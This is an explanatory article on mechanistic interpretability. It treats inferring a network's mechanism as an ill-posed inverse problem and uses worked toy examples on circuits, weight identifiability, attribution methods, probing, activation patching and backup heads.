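# Inferring a neural network's internal mechanism from its behaviour, and choosing among rival explanations

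## Why can the same behaviour have several explanations?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to work out how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Researchers run the network on chosen inputs, record the activity inside it, and sometimes alter one part to see what changes. From this they infer a mechanism. For example, they might infer that one group of units picks out the subject of a sentence and another copies it to the end. An explanation here is a simpler description of the network's computation, meant to answer stated questions about the network. Several explanations usually fit the observations, so researchers have to choose among them on other grounds. Most often they prefer an explanation that is simple or has few parts, but this can lead them to choose the wrong one.

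### From mechanism to behaviour and back

A neural network is a chain of arithmetic steps. The input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and each layer turns the list it receives into a new one. Every unit in a layer multiplies the incoming numbers by its own weights, adds up the products and usually applies a simple non-linear rule, such as replacing negative results with zero. The units' values for a given input are called activations. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write a network of n layers as a recursion, where a₀ = x is the input, aₖ = fₖ(aₖ₋₁) gives the activations of layer k, and y = aₙ is the output. Training sets the weights through many small corrections, so no engineer writes the mechanism down.

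Running a neural network is a forward problem, in which we calculate the activations and output from the weights and an input. Interpretability works back from behaviour to mechanism, so it is an inverse problem, one that goes from effects to causes. CT scanners solve an inverse problem when they compute an image of the body from X-ray measurements, as do geophysicists when they estimate the density of the Earth's interior from its gravity field.

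Interpretability has an advantage over geophysics, because researchers can read every weight and activation of a network but cannot open up the Earth. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on the field's statistical foundations, cites this full access and the freedom to make any intervention as reasons why interpretability is better placed than other sciences. But a list of several billion weights doesn't explain how the network works. Researchers still have to find a short description that could stand in for the weights, and more than one may be adequate.

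### Hadamard's conditions

The French mathematician Jacques Hadamard introduced the idea of a well-posed problem in 1902, in a paper on partial differential equations. According to *Inverse Problems in Classical and Quantum Physics* (2009), his first definition required only that a solution exist for arbitrary data and be unique; the stability requirement came later. *Introduction to Regularization and Learning Methods for Inverse Problems* (2025) gives the modern definition, which has three conditions: every set of data has a solution, there is only one, and it changes continuously with the data. A problem that fails any of these conditions is ill-posed, as most inverse problems are.

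The stability condition is the least intuitive, and the lecture notes illustrate it with differentiation. Suppose someone measures a curve to find its slope, and the measurement error is a small ripple of height δ with k waves across the interval. This adds an error of height 2πkδ to the slope. With a ripple of height 0.001 and a thousand waves, the slope is off by more than 6, though the measured curve looks perfect.

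Much interpretability research looks for circuits, which are subsets of a network's components and connections that researchers credit with a behaviour. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines an interpretation as a more abstract model whose output stays within a set error of the circuit's output, and observes that every circuit is trivially an interpretation of itself. An explanation can therefore fail to exist only if researchers restrict which explanations are admissible. They might allow only ten components, for example, or only a linear rule, and find that nothing that small or that simple fits.

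Even a small network's behaviour can have several explanations. Méloux and colleagues studied small networks trained on toy tasks, where a researcher can list and check every candidate explanation. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that they found several circuits that reproduced the same behaviour, and several interpretations of a single circuit.

Stability fails when a trivial change in the examples produces a different mechanism. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in automated circuit search. A researcher defines a concept such as "crocodile" by a set of photographs, and swapping a few of them for equivalent ones can change the resulting circuit unpredictably. The paper's method reruns the search on many random subsets of the examples, keeps the components that nearly always appear, and makes no decision about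 those that appear less consistently. The resulting circuit provably stays the same under a limited number of insertions, deletions and substitutions in the example set. A circuit with this guarantee can still have a rival that fits just as well.

"Ill-posed" also has a looser use in this literature. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) calls interpretability research ill-posed because the field has no agreed, usable definition of its subject. That complaint is fair, but it differs from Hadamard's conditions, which concern the answers to a question that is already defined.

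### Two units that always agree

A very small case shows how non-uniqueness arises. A network has two internal units, h1 and h2, and both carry the value x on every input. The output is 2x. A researcher proposes the explanation

output = a·h1 + b·h2

and wants to know a and b. Since both units equal x, the right-hand side is (a + b)x, and the observations require only that a + b = 2. The pair (1, 1) fits. So does (2, 0), in which h2 contributes nothing, and so does (3, −1), in which h2 cancels part of h1's contribution. A million more inputs would not help, because each yields the same equation again. This is underspecification: the observations are too few or too weak to separate rival explanations.

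*Bayesian inference for inverse problems* shows three quite different input signals whose outputs are practically indistinguishable. A good fit to the data is therefore not enough to choose between them, and extra information is needed. One common way to supply it is a regulariser, a penalty or restriction that favours some explanations over others that fit equally well. Three common penalties are the sum of the squared coefficients, the sum of their absolute values (L1), and the number of coefficients that are not zero (L0).

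| (a, b) | Sum of squares | L1 | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (0.5, 1.5) | 2.5 | 2 | 2 |
| (2, 0) | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| (0, 2) | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| (3, −1) | 10 | 4 | 2 |

Every pair on the line has the form (1 + t, 1 − t). Its sum of squares is 2 + 2t², which is smallest at t = 0, so minimising this penalty gives only (1, 1). L1 equals 2 for every t between −1 and 1, so all the non-negative pairs tie. L0, the number of non-zero coefficients, is smallest at (2, 0) and (0, 2), which also tie. A preference for few non-zero coefficients also underlies sparse autoencoders, small networks that rebuild activations from a few active units.

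Statisticians see the same pattern in regression with duplicated predictors. Breheny, in *High dimensional data analysis (BIOS 7240)*, works through a nearly identical problem in which the L1 penalty leaves infinitely many solutions along a line. Adding a squared penalty to the L1 penalty, as Zou and Hastie (2005) proposed in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, gives a single solution with equal coefficients. Lecture slides by Kempe and Rosenberg (2019) give the rule of thumb that L1 spreads weight over identical features arbitrarily, while the squared penalty spreads it evenly. All the tied solutions predict equally well on such data, so the choice among them matters only to someone who wants an explanation, which here consists entirely of a claim about how the weight is split between the units.

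Now suppose that the network's actual weights are 0.5 and 1.5. The sum of squares returns (1, 1), with no tie to serve as a warning, and the answer is wrong. L0 offers two answers, both wrong. L1 has the right one somewhere among infinitely many. An experiment settles it at once: set h1 to zero, feed in x = 1, and the output is 1.5, so b = 1.5 and a = 0.5. Researchers call this kind of experiment ablation, the removal of a component's contribution, by setting it to zero, to an average or to a value from another input. (In a network this small they could simply read the weights. In a large one many layers lie between a unit and the output, and they have to measure the effect.)

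Adding the ablation makes the weights identifiable, which means that the available observations and the stated assumptions determine them uniquely, apart from differences the researcher declared harmless in advance. In many problems, the order of the units is one such difference.

Stability can fail in almost the same network, where the two units differ very slightly. Suppose that on one input h1 and h2 are both 1 and the output is 2, and that on another h1 is 1, h2 is 1.01 and the output is 2.01. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 0.01·b = 0.01, so the only solution is a = 1, b = 1. But if we misread the second output as 2.02, an error of about half a per cent, the solution becomes a = 0, b = 2, which puts all the weight on h2. Misreading it as 2.00 puts all the weight on h1 instead.

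The same arithmetic applies to full-sized language models. In *Mechanistic Tomography*, Erramilli (2026) considers a researcher who simultaneously pushes on two attention heads, which are components that carry information from one word position to another. If the heads' effects are x₂ and x₅ and the known sizes of the pushes are a₂ and a₅, the experiment measures only the sum a₂x₂ + a₅x₅. Repeating it measures the sum more precisely but doesn't show how much each head contributed. Pushing the heads in a different proportion gives a second equation, so the researcher can solve for both effects. Erramilli writes the general problem as y = Ax + w, where each row of A describes one intervention, x holds the unknown effects, and w is whatever the linear model leaves out. In a real network w is seldom negligible. The network's response to a large push is nonlinear, while a very small push magnifies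 any measurement error because the method divides by the size of the push.

### Pathways that would each be enough

If the two units have weights of 0.5 and 1.5, neither can produce the output 2x without the other. Networks also contain backup pathways. A behaviour is overdetermined when several pathways are each sufficient to produce it, and *The Dead Salmons* works through the smallest possible example.

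A small network takes an input X that is 0 or 1. Two units, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1, so the output always equals X. There are four candidate circuits: neither unit, A alone, B alone, and both. The usual test of a circuit sets everything outside it to zero and compares the outputs with those of the full network. The empty circuit always outputs 0, so it is wrong when X is 1, but the other three match the full network on every input.

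A preference for the smallest circuit eliminates the circuit with both units and leaves A alone and B alone. Swapping A and B doesn't change the network, so no preference that treats them alike can choose between these two circuits. A researcher can instead test them by setting A to 1 while X is 0. The network then outputs 1, but the circuit with B alone predicts 0 because A has no influence in it. Setting B to 1 while X is 0 likewise refutes the circuit with A alone. Only the circuit with both units survives, even though the preference for small circuits had eliminated it.

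Ablation worked well on the earlier network, but its results are easy to misread here. Removing either A or B alone doesn't change the output, because the other unit suffices. A researcher who took "no change" to mean "not involved" would wrongly rule out both units. Language models show similar compensation, called the hydra effect. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and credit a component with too much. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a claim that a certain layer retrieves factual knowledge about Paris. Even when an experiment shows that the layer matters, it is hard to tell whether its computation is sufficient or is one of several that jointly produce the answer.

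*The Dead Salmons* proposes restricting the class of admissible explanations to deal with underspecification, and asking richer questions, typically through more targeted interventions, to deal with overdetermination. But the remedies don't match the problems so neatly. In the network with weights 0.5 and 1.5, restriction produced a unique but false answer, and an intervention produced the true one. A restriction leads to the right answer only if the network satisfies it. Joshi and colleagues illustrate the value of richer questions with two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look, weigh and feel the same and can be told apart only with a magnet.

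### Questions, admissible explanations and error

The title of *The Dead Salmons* refers to a 2009 demonstration in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis at the time reported brain regions that predicted the emotional content of the pictures, because the researchers had run many statistical comparisons without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons* argues that interpretability has similar problems and a deeper one, and it proposes a common form for stating any interpretability claim.

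The form has three ingredients. One is a distribution μ over the questions that the explanation should answer, such as "what is the output on this input?" or "what would it be if this unit were zero?" Another is the class of admissible explanations: circuits, linear rules, or whatever the researcher will accept. The last is an error measure D, which compares the explanation's answer with the network's. Writing q(N) for the network's true answer to question q, and S(e, q) for the answer that explanation e gives, the expected error is

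L(e) = mean, over questions q drawn from μ, of D( q(N), S(e, q) ).

The best explanation is the admissible one with the smallest L. The task is identifiable if only one admissible explanation has that smallest L, again ignoring differences declared harmless beforehand.

For the two units, suppose the questions are about ordinary outputs, the class is all pairs (a, b), and D is the squared difference. Then L(a, b) = (2 − a − b)² × (mean of x²), which is zero along the line a + b = 2. If we also ask what happens when h1 is zero, L gains a term proportional to (1.5 − b)² and is zero only at (0.5, 1.5). In general, if some admissible explanation answers every question exactly, adding questions can shrink the set of perfect explanations but never enlarge it.

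Existing methods already involve these three choices, mostly implicitly. For example, a circuit's faithfulness is how closely it reproduces the full network's behaviour under a stated test. Scoring a circuit by faithfulness means choosing subgraphs as the class, ablation of everything outside the circuit as the question, and some distance between output distributions as the error.

Four things can go wrong, and the paper separates them because they need different fixes. Estimation error covers variation from finite data, analysis settings or the random choices in a training run, as well as missing statistical corrections like the one behind the salmon result. The misread output of 2.02 is an example, and better measurement fixes it.

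Misspecification means that even the best admissible explanation fits badly. If the network computed x², no choice of a and b would work across all inputs. The minimum of L stays high in such cases, and the paper recommends that researchers routinely report that minimum.

Non-identifiability means that incompatible explanations have the same expected error, as with all the values of a and b on the line a + b = 2. Collecting more data of the same kind does not resolve this. The proper result to report is then the whole set, "any a and b that sum to 2", rather than the one pair the software happened to return.

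The remaining failure is a mismatch between the measurement and the claim. If the weights are 0 and 2, unit h1 still carries x perfectly, so a probe (a simple model trained to read a property off the activations) would recover x from h1 without error, even though the network doesn't use h1. Repeating the analysis on a network with random weights exposes many such mismatches. Subtler mismatches affect the scores themselves. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that the standard circuit test replaces the signals outside the circuit, which changes the conditions the circuit operates in. They find that when two circuits are the same size, the resulting faithfulness score can be higher for the one that reproduces the model's behaviour less well.

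An experiment that makes a specified intervention on a component identifies the effect of that intervention on the network's output. It does not establish that the mechanism resides in that component, because a backup pathway may perform the same function.

The paper concedes that its framework doesn't prevent a researcher from choosing the questions and the class so that a favourite explanation wins. It requires only that the researcher make the choice visible. The framework is also not meant for exploratory work, where the aim is to come up with hypotheses. The paper's boldest claim, that the most common interpretability tasks are not identifiable, rests on a survey of reported failures and on the example with A and B. The paper leaves a general account of which tasks have a unique answer to future work.

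## How much can inputs and outputs alone reveal?

Researchers can often run a network without being able to look inside it. For example, a company may let users send inputs to its model and see the outputs, but nothing else. How far those outputs narrow the choice of explanation depends on which inputs the researcher can use and what they already know about the type of network.

### What a finite test leaves open

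A system with five inputs and one output, each either 0 or 1, has 2⁵ = 32 possible input combinations. If a tester records the output for 20 of them, each of the other 12 outputs could still be 0 or 1, so 2¹² = 4,096 functions fit the results. For any untested combination, half of those functions return 1 and half return 0. The tester therefore can't use the 20 results to predict the other 12 without assuming something about the system.

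If a system has five binary inputs and one binary output, testing 31 of the 32 possible input combinations still leaves two candidate functions. With 30 binary inputs, a complete test would take more than a billion runs. Even a complete test only establishes which function the system computes, not the mechanism behind it. Inferring a system's goals from its behaviour is difficult for a similar reason.

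Now suppose the tester knows that the system checks whether an odd number of inputs in some fixed group are 1, and perhaps inverts the answer. There are 64 candidates, because there are 32 possible groups and two versions of each. Six well-chosen tests identify the right one. Setting every input to 0 shows whether the system inverts the answer, and setting one input at a time to 1, with the rest at 0, shows which inputs belong to the group. The tester can then predict the 26 untested cases with certainty.

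The certainty depends entirely on the assumption, which these six tests can't check because each of the 64 possible patterns of results fits exactly one candidate. For example, if the system actually takes a majority vote of its five inputs, all six outputs are 0, and the tester wrongly concludes that the output is always 0.

### Recovering weights from queries

For a neural network, the architecture serves as that assumption. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (Rolnick and Körding, 2019) showed that it is often possible to work out a network's weights from its outputs when its units use the rule relu(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Researchers had long thought this was impossible because each weight affects the output in such a complicated way.

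As long as no unit switches on or off, such a network is linear, so its output changes at a constant rate as the input moves. When a unit switches, the rate changes, and the graph of the output has a crease. The method finds the creases and works out which unit causes each one.

1. Draw long straight lines through the input space and query points along each. If the slope between one pair of neighbouring points differs from the slope between the next pair, there is a crease nearby, and further queries close in on it.
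2. Query many short segments around each crease point, find where they cross the crease, and fit a flat surface through the crossings.
3. Look for the crease far away on the same surface. A first-layer unit with weights w and bias b switches where w·x + b = 0, which is a flat surface running through the whole input space. If the crease is still there, it belongs to a first-layer unit, and the equation of the surface gives w and b up to a common factor.
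4. If the crease bends, it belongs to a later layer. A later unit receives the outputs of earlier units, so its crease changes direction wherever it crosses one of theirs. The size of the bend gives the weight between the two units. These measurements also show on which side of its crease the earlier unit is active.

Rolnick and Körding prove that the procedure works for fully connected ReLU networks of any depth if two conditions hold. The linear rule must change at every crease, which can fail if a whole layer is off for some inputs, and the creases of any two connected units must cross somewhere. The proof also excludes some special weight settings, which have probability zero if the weights are drawn at random.

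They tried the method on networks with random weights, networks trained to memorise arbitrary labels for 1,000 random points, and networks trained to read handwritten digits. It recovered the first layer of networks with two, three and four layers, and the second layer of two-layer networks, with very small errors. However, the networks were small, and the layers that the experiments did not vary had only ten units. The method sometimes failed to recover a small fraction of second-layer weights. Some of these are impossible for any method to recover, because if two connected units are never on at the same time, a small change to the weight between them has no effect on any output.

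### Differences that outputs never show

Two kinds of change never affect a ReLU network's outputs. One is reordering the units in a layer along with their weights; a layer of ten units has 3,628,800 possible orders. The other is rescaling a unit, which means multiplying its incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number. For example, 3·relu(2x) = 6·relu(x). Researchers treat networks that differ only in these ways as equivalent and ask whether the outputs determine everything else.

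Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres (2023), in *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network*, prove that they do under certain conditions. Take two networks with the same layer sizes that return identical outputs throughout some region of the input space. Their weights then match, apart from order and scale, if both networks satisfy the following:

- no unit's incoming weights are a combination of those of other units in its layer, which implies that no hidden layer is wider than the layer before it;
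- every hidden unit switches somewhere within the region under observation;
- each of those switches affects the output;
- the creases of later layers don't line up into a complete flat surface that could pass for the crease of an earlier unit.

Observing a network on a limited range of inputs can leave its behaviour elsewhere undetermined. Suppose a network with one hidden unit computes relu(x + a) − a, where a is positive, and is observed only for x ≥ 1. The unit switches at −a, outside the observed region, so every observed output is x, whatever the value of a. But at x = −100, a network with a = 2 returns −2 and one with a = 50 returns −50.

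One network has two inputs and three hidden ReLU units, with incoming weights (0, 2), (1, −1) and (−1, −1), and its output is the sum of the three units. Because the three weight vectors add up to zero, reversing the sign of every incoming weight gives a second network with the same output for every input. On the input (3, 1), both networks return 4. In the original, the first two units are active, with a value of 2 each, while in the reversed network only the third is active, with a value of 4. A researcher who sees only inputs and outputs therefore cannot tell which units are active.

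Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, drop the restriction on layer widths. They prove that every fully connected ReLU architecture with at least two units in its input layer and in each hidden layer has some identifiable weight settings. These settings form an open set, so any sufficiently small change to one of them gives another identifiable setting. A network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output has nine weights and biases. Each hidden unit can be rescaled without changing the outputs, so the outputs can determine seven numbers.

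The "most" in Grillo and Montúfar's title refers to architectures, not weight settings, and they leave open how large the set of identifiable weight settings is. They also read Rolnick and Körding's earlier result more narrowly than its abstract suggests. On their account, the argument shows only that a network is unique among networks that meet the argument's assumptions, and even then some signs in the last hidden layer can remain ambiguous, as in the three-unit example. The new theorem compares an identifiable network with every other weight setting of the same architecture.

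Grillo and Montúfar show that a network with no superfluous units is not always identifiable from its inputs and outputs. Their construction includes two units that are active on every input, so relu has no effect on them. Suppose these units carry positive quantities s and t, and the next layer uses both. We can make the first unit carry s + t instead and have the next layer subtract the second unit from it. The outputs stay the same, so they don't determine whether the first unit represents s or s + t, even though no network with fewer units could produce them in this construction.

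### What the theorems require

These results all assume that the outputs are known exactly. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues cite a proof that networks can compute functions closer and closer to zero even though any weights that produce those functions must grow without limit. Two networks that behave almost identically can therefore have very different weights. This is the failure of stability from Hadamard's list, and it limits what the theorems imply about two trained models that agree on nearly every test.

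The identifiability theorems above also assume that the researcher knows the outputs throughout a region, which no finite set of examples provides. In *Local Identifiability of Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2022), Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc study what a fixed, finite sample can reveal. They give numerical tests, based on the rank of a matrix, for whether the outputs on that sample rule out all other weight settings close to the actual one, though more distant settings may still fit. If a network returns one number per input, a sample of 100 inputs supplies at most 100 equations, too few to determine thousands of weights. In 2022 they knew of no algorithm that fully recovers a deep ReLU network from a finite sample given in advance. Rolnick and Körding avoid this problem by choosing each query based on earlier answers.

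These theorems do not cover transformers, the architecture behind current language models. The method relies on creases between flat pieces of the network's output, but transformers' attention layers use a smooth function called softmax, which leaves no such pieces or creases. Rolnick and Körding thought a version for smooth functions might be possible but did not supply one. A user of a language model also sends whole words, so they cannot move the input gradually along a straight line. The interface may return only sampled text or rounded probabilities, and adding noise to the outputs is enough to defeat the method. Grillo and Montúfar mention that researchers have started to classify the weight symmetries of transformers, a much earlier step than recovering the weights.

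An outsider who recovered every weight would only be in the same position as someone who had downloaded an open model. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues argue that interpreting a layer makes more sense when the function determines the weights. They have a point, because this rules out cases like the three-unit network, where the active units depend on which version someone has. But knowing the weights is not enough to explain the network, since Méloux and colleagues' toy circuits had several interpretations.

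### Explaining one prediction at a time

Other methods explain a single prediction rather than the whole network. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), introduced in 2016, fits a simple model, called a local surrogate, that approximates the network near one input. For a text classifier, it works as follows.

1. Treat each word of the text as either present or absent.
2. Make many copies of the text with random words removed, and run the network on each copy.
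3. Give each copy z a weight π(z), which is larger the closer the copy is to the original text.
4. Fit a linear rule g by minimising the sum of π(z)·(f(z) − g(z))², where f(z) is the network's output, while allowing at most K words to have non-zero coefficients. The original version selects the words with an L1 penalty.
5. Present the coefficients as the explanation.

Suppose a classifier scores how favourable a review is, and only the words "not" and "bad" affect the score. The score is 0.8 with both words, 0.4 with "not" alone, 0.1 with "bad" alone and 0.5 with neither. If these four versions of the review are weighted equally, the best linear rule gives "not" a coefficient of 0.3 and "bad" a coefficient of zero. The sparse explanation therefore leaves out "bad", even though deleting it from the version with both words halves the score. The rule also misses all four scores by 0.2, because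 a sum of separate effects can't express how "not" reverses the effect of "bad".

Giving less weight to distant copies changes the coefficients. If each missing word cuts a copy's weight to a quarter, they become 0.54 and 0.24. We can't tell from the network's behaviour which weighting is right.

Attribution methods assign each part of an input a share of the responsibility for the output. Perturbation-based methods do this by removing or altering parts and recording how the output changes. The simplest removes one part at a time. Another uses the Shapley value, from game theory, which is the average effect of adding a part when the parts are added one by one, taken over every possible order.

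| Method | "not" | "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one word | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| LIME, distant copies count less | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| LIME, all copies count equally | 0.30 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.30 | 0 |

These methods use the same four scores, which cover every combination of the two words. More data would not make them agree, because they summarise the scores differently. Removing one word at a time also gives both words zero when either word alone is enough for a high score, as with units A and B in the overdetermined network.

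Gradient-based methods measure how fast the output changes as each input number changes. They usually need access to the network's weights, but someone with exact outputs can estimate these rates by making small changes to the input. Integrated gradients, a popular variant, adds up the rates along a path from a neutral baseline input to the actual input.

### Different attributions for the same output

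A network that returns the larger of two inputs shows how unstable gradients can be. On the input (1, 0.999), the output is 1 and the gradient attributes it all to the first input. On (0.999, 1), the output is still 1, but the gradient attributes it all to the second. Integrated gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) switches in the same way, whereas the Shapley values stay close to 0.5 for each input.

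In 2019 Dombrowski and colleagues found the same weakness in image classifiers. They constructed inputs that changed the attribution map arbitrarily while leaving the output the same. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats this as underspecification. If the output determined the attribution meant to explain it, a change to the input that preserved the output would also preserve the attribution.

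That argument is right about attributions offered as explanations of an output. But a gradient measures only the effect of a very small change, and in the network that returns the larger input, it measures that effect correctly both times. It is a mistake to treat it as a general account of which input matters. Other evidence against attributions is harder to explain away. For example, some saliency maps (heat maps of the pixels that supposedly matter) still look plausible on randomised networks.

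The altered copies that LIME tests often look unlike any real input, so a developer could build a model that follows one rule on realistic inputs and another on the copies. LIME would then describe the second rule, even though the model applies the first to real users' inputs.

In 2024 Bilodeau and colleagues proved that attribution methods that are both complete and linear can be no better than random guessing at predicting, for example, whether a small increase in an input would raise the output. The result holds for reasonably rich classes of model. Attributions are complete if they add up to the difference between the model's output on the given input and its output on a baseline. They are linear if, when a model is the sum of two others, its attributions are the sums of theirs. Both properties are appealing, and integrated gradients and Shapley values have both.

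An example with a single input shows why. Suppose one network computes f(x) = x and another computes g(x) = relu(4x) − relu(6x − 3). Both return 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1. But g peaks at x = 0.5 and then falls, so a small increase from x = 1 lowers g and raises f. With 0 as the baseline, any complete method must still give the input an attribution of 1 in both cases.

*The Dead Salmons* summarises the result as showing that no attribution method satisfies intuitive requirements across broad classes of model. The theorem is narrower, because it doesn't cover methods that aren't complete. A plain gradient is one of these, and it gets the question about small increases right by definition. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding what one wants to know and testing the network on exactly that, which is often simpler than computing attributions. The more recent framework in *The Dead Salmons*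 takes a similar approach. For the review, it would mean reporting the error of 0.2 alongside LIME's coefficients.

Direct testing settles questions about outputs, but rival mechanisms can survive it. Write n = 1 if "not" is present and b = 1 if "bad" is present. Both of these formulas reproduce all four scores exactly:

score = 0.5 − 0.1n − 0.4b + 0.8·relu(n + b − 1)

score = 0.5 − 0.1n + 0.4b − 0.8·relu(b − n)

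In the first mechanism, a unit detects "not" and "bad" together and raises the score. In the second, a unit detects "bad" without "not" and lowers the score. If we could set both n and b to 0.5, the first formula would give 0.25 and the second 0.65, and a search for creases would distinguish them. But a review can't contain half a word, so no query in ordinary text can tell the two mechanisms apart.

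## What is gained by observing and altering the network's inside?

A researcher can tell the review classifier's two possible mechanisms apart by reading the hidden unit's activation on a single review that contains both "not" and "bad". The value is 1 in the first mechanism and 0 in the second.

Language models are harder to analyse because they have thousands of units per layer and nobody has narrowed the possible explanations to two formulas. Researchers instead ask which properties they can decode from the activations and which activations affect the output.

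### Reading a property off the activations

Researchers who want to know whether a layer carries information about sentiment can train a probe. They run the network on texts labelled positive or negative, record the vector of activations a at that layer, and fit a rule such as

ŷ = σ(w·a + b),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and w and b belong to the probe. The network itself stays unchanged. If the rule labels new texts correctly, sentiment is linearly decodable from the layer. This excludes any explanation in which the network has lost the information by that point.

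Some of the accuracy may come from the probe rather than the network. A probe for parts of speech is trained on the same words many times and can memorise that "table" is a noun. Hewitt and Liang therefore proposed control tasks in 2019, giving each word a random label and training the same kind of probe on those labels. Comparing accuracy on the real and random labels measures how selective the probe is for the real property, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains.

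Even a selective probe doesn't show whether the network uses the information the probe reads, as with the unit h1, which carried x but had no effect on the output. The probe's weights don't show whether the network uses it either. With a squared penalty, a probe trained on both h1 and h2 would weight them equally, even though the network doesn't use h1.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found the same problem in a probe for truthfulness. The experiment split the probe's direction into features from a sparse autoencoder and removed selected features from the model. Removing features chosen with the help of their activation statistics changed the model's behaviour in only 17.6% of cases, though this was nearly three times as often as removing the features most closely aligned with the probe.

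Transformers trained on bracket sequences give a clearer case, because the correct mechanism is known. To close brackets properly, a network must identify the most recent bracket that is still open. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports that probes could read this bracket, the nesting depth and a distance variable. Removing the directions for depth and distance had almost no effect on performance, whereas blocking attention to the relevant open bracket destroyed it. The two tests aren't quite comparable, since one edits directions in the activations and the other cuts an attention link.

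A failed probe is also weak evidence that a network doesn't use the information the probe was looking for. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines image models that count objects. In the middle layers, probes recovered little about the count from the positions containing objects, but swapping the activations there changed the model's answer. In the final layer, swaps at those positions no longer changed the answer, even though probes could read the count from them accurately.

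### Swapping activations between two runs

Researchers have to change an activation to learn whether the network uses it. The simplest way is to set it to zero, but the component may never take that value in practice. Activation patching instead replaces the activation with its value from another input. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses patching partly because it gives components only values they would actually take.

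The standard example is indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", the model should continue with "Mary". Researchers score it by a difference in logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next words. Here the difference is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe three runs:

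1. In the clean run, the model processes the original prompt, and the researcher stores every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, it processes an altered prompt, such as one in which Mary gives the apple, so that the right answer becomes "John".
3. In the patched run, the researcher repeats one of these runs but inserts a single component's activation from the other. Everything downstream then proceeds as usual.

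Patching can go in two directions. Noising puts a corrupted activation into the clean run, to test whether the component is necessary. Denoising puts a clean activation into the corrupted run, to test whether the component is sufficient to restore the answer. Suppose the logit difference is 3 in the clean run and −3 in the corrupted one. If noising one attention head lowers the difference from 3 to 1, the head accounts for a third of the gap of 6 between the two runs.

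This result rules out explanations in which the head has no influence on the choice between the two names in these prompts. It doesn't show whether the head computes the answer or passes on something an earlier component computed.

The choice of corrupted prompt also limits what the experiment can detect. Both prompts above call for a name, so a head that only signals "a name comes next" may have the same activation in both, and swapping it would then change nothing. Mueller and colleagues point out that if the corrupted prompt contains a random name instead, the experiment tests why the model prefers the correct name to a random one.

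### When either of two components is enough

Noising and denoising can lead to opposite conclusions about the same component. Suppose two units, A and B, are both on in the clean run and both off in the corrupted run. The table shows the output for three ways of combining them.

| A | B | A OR B | A AND B | A + B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
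| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Noising starts from the top row, where both units are on. If the output is the OR of the two units, switching off either one alone leaves the output at 1, so testing one unit at a time identifies neither, as in the earlier network with two copies of X. If the output is their AND, switching off either unit changes it to 0, so the same tests identify both.

Denoising starts from the bottom row and reverses the result. With OR, restoring either unit brings back the output, so the test detects both units. With AND, restoring one unit alone does nothing, so the test detects neither. With a sum, both kinds of test detect both units, and each unit accounts for half of the change.

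*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) traces the failure in the OR case to the definition of a cause used in most of these experiments. On that definition, A causes an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without A. When A and B are both on, turning off only one of them would not change the output, so neither counts as a cause. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) recommends combining noising with denoising, because standard circuit searches often detect only part of an OR gate.

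Removing both units at once also exposes the redundancy. The joint effect minus the two separate effects is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 for OR, 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 for AND, and 2 − 1 − 1 = 0 for the sum. A positive result means that each unit can compensate for the loss of the other. However, the number of possible tests grows quickly as more units are removed together. GPT-2 small, an early language model that researchers often study, has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three.

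### Backup heads and counterweights

The hydra effect is a much larger version of the OR problem. In 2023 McGrath and colleagues found that after they removed a component from a language model, later attention layers contributed more to the answer. Researchers now usually call this self-repair. In the IOI task, three "name-mover" heads in GPT-2 small help to write the correct name into the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three changes the logit difference by only 0.28, from an original 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate.

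Gong and colleagues also prove that tests on the intact model can fail to distinguish a backup from an irrelevant unit. For example, suppose the output is the larger of p and b, with p = 1 and b = 0.5, and a third unit, n = 0.5, affects nothing. In the intact network, b and n have the same activation, the output's gradient with respect to each is zero, and removing either one leaves the output unchanged. Removing p lowers the output to 0.5. Removing b as well then lowers it to 0, while removing n instead has no further effect.

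In real models, their method measures each head's effect with the primary heads present and again with them removed, then ranks the heads by how much the effect has grown. In GPT-2 small, a known backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head about 94% of the time, against 67% for the best method that uses only the intact model. The figure fell to about 40% when the researchers instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, so the backups respond to the loss of the primary heads in particular. The test favours the method somewhat, because researchers originally identified the backups by removing the name movers. The method also needs someone to specify the primary heads.

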